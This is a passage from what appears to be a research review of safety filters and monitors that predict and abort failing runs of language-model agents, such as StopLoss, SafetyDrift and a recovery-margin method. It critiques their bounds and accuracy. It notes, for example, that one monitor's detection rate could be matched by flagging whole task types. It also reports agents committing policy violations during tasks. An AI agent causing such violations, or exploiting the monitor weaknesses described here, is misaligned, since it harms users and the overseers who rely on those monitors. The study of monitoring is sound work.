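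Einbinder and colleagues also bound how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If the unfiltered model answers every prompt safely with probability p, the bound is

P(interference with a safe answer) ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

With p = 0.9, this is 11% for c = 0.5 and 44% for c = 0.8. The proof doesn't hold for learned values, so the researchers set c by conformal calibration on safe answers. This calibration doesn't limit missed failures.

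On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% on each. A method that uses the same learned values to shift all the probabilities reached 91%, 80% and 89%. When the researchers added random noise to the values, the filter still did better than this method in nearly every test. An error changes the filter's decision only for tokens whose values are near c, whereas the other method is affected by errors in every value. But the same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the filter may have learned that model's mistakes.

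### Failure values for agents that use tools

Language models now act as agents that send emails, edit files and buy things, and some researchers train similar values for them. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor on completed runs, labelling every stretch of a failed run as a reason to abort, and stops new runs when the monitor's score crosses a threshold. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) finds the first serious error that the agent never corrected and labels only what follows as part of the failure. This is closer to finding where a dead end begins, although a better agent might still have recovered from that error.

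*ProbGuard* (2025) and *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) estimate the chance of a violation from Markov chains fitted to agents' behaviour. Dhodapkar and Pishori sorted each step of 357 runs into five risk levels, based on the data the agent had seen, the tools it had used and whether its actions were reversible. With no time limit, their model predicts a violation with probability 1 from every level. They conclude that any unsupervised agent will eventually cause one, but this follows only because their model has no state for finishing the task safely. In their data, only 3% of code-debugging runs ended in a violation. They avoid the problem by predicting only a few steps ahead.

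The monitor detected 94.7% of violations in the test runs, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. Most of this accuracy may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations. Flagging every run of those two types, without looking at what the agent did, would have caught 97% of all violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs.

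*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the original idea of a dead end. Its value is the smallest safety margin an agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative value means failure is unavoidable. In one test, a shopping agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to keep the total under $50. A cart is a dead end if it would still exceed $50 without its five most expensive items. The trained agent succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o.

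In a driving simulation, the agent reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But it recognised only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy could not save the car. Pandya and colleagues trained the value with double Q-learning and a discount, which can hide failures far in the future.
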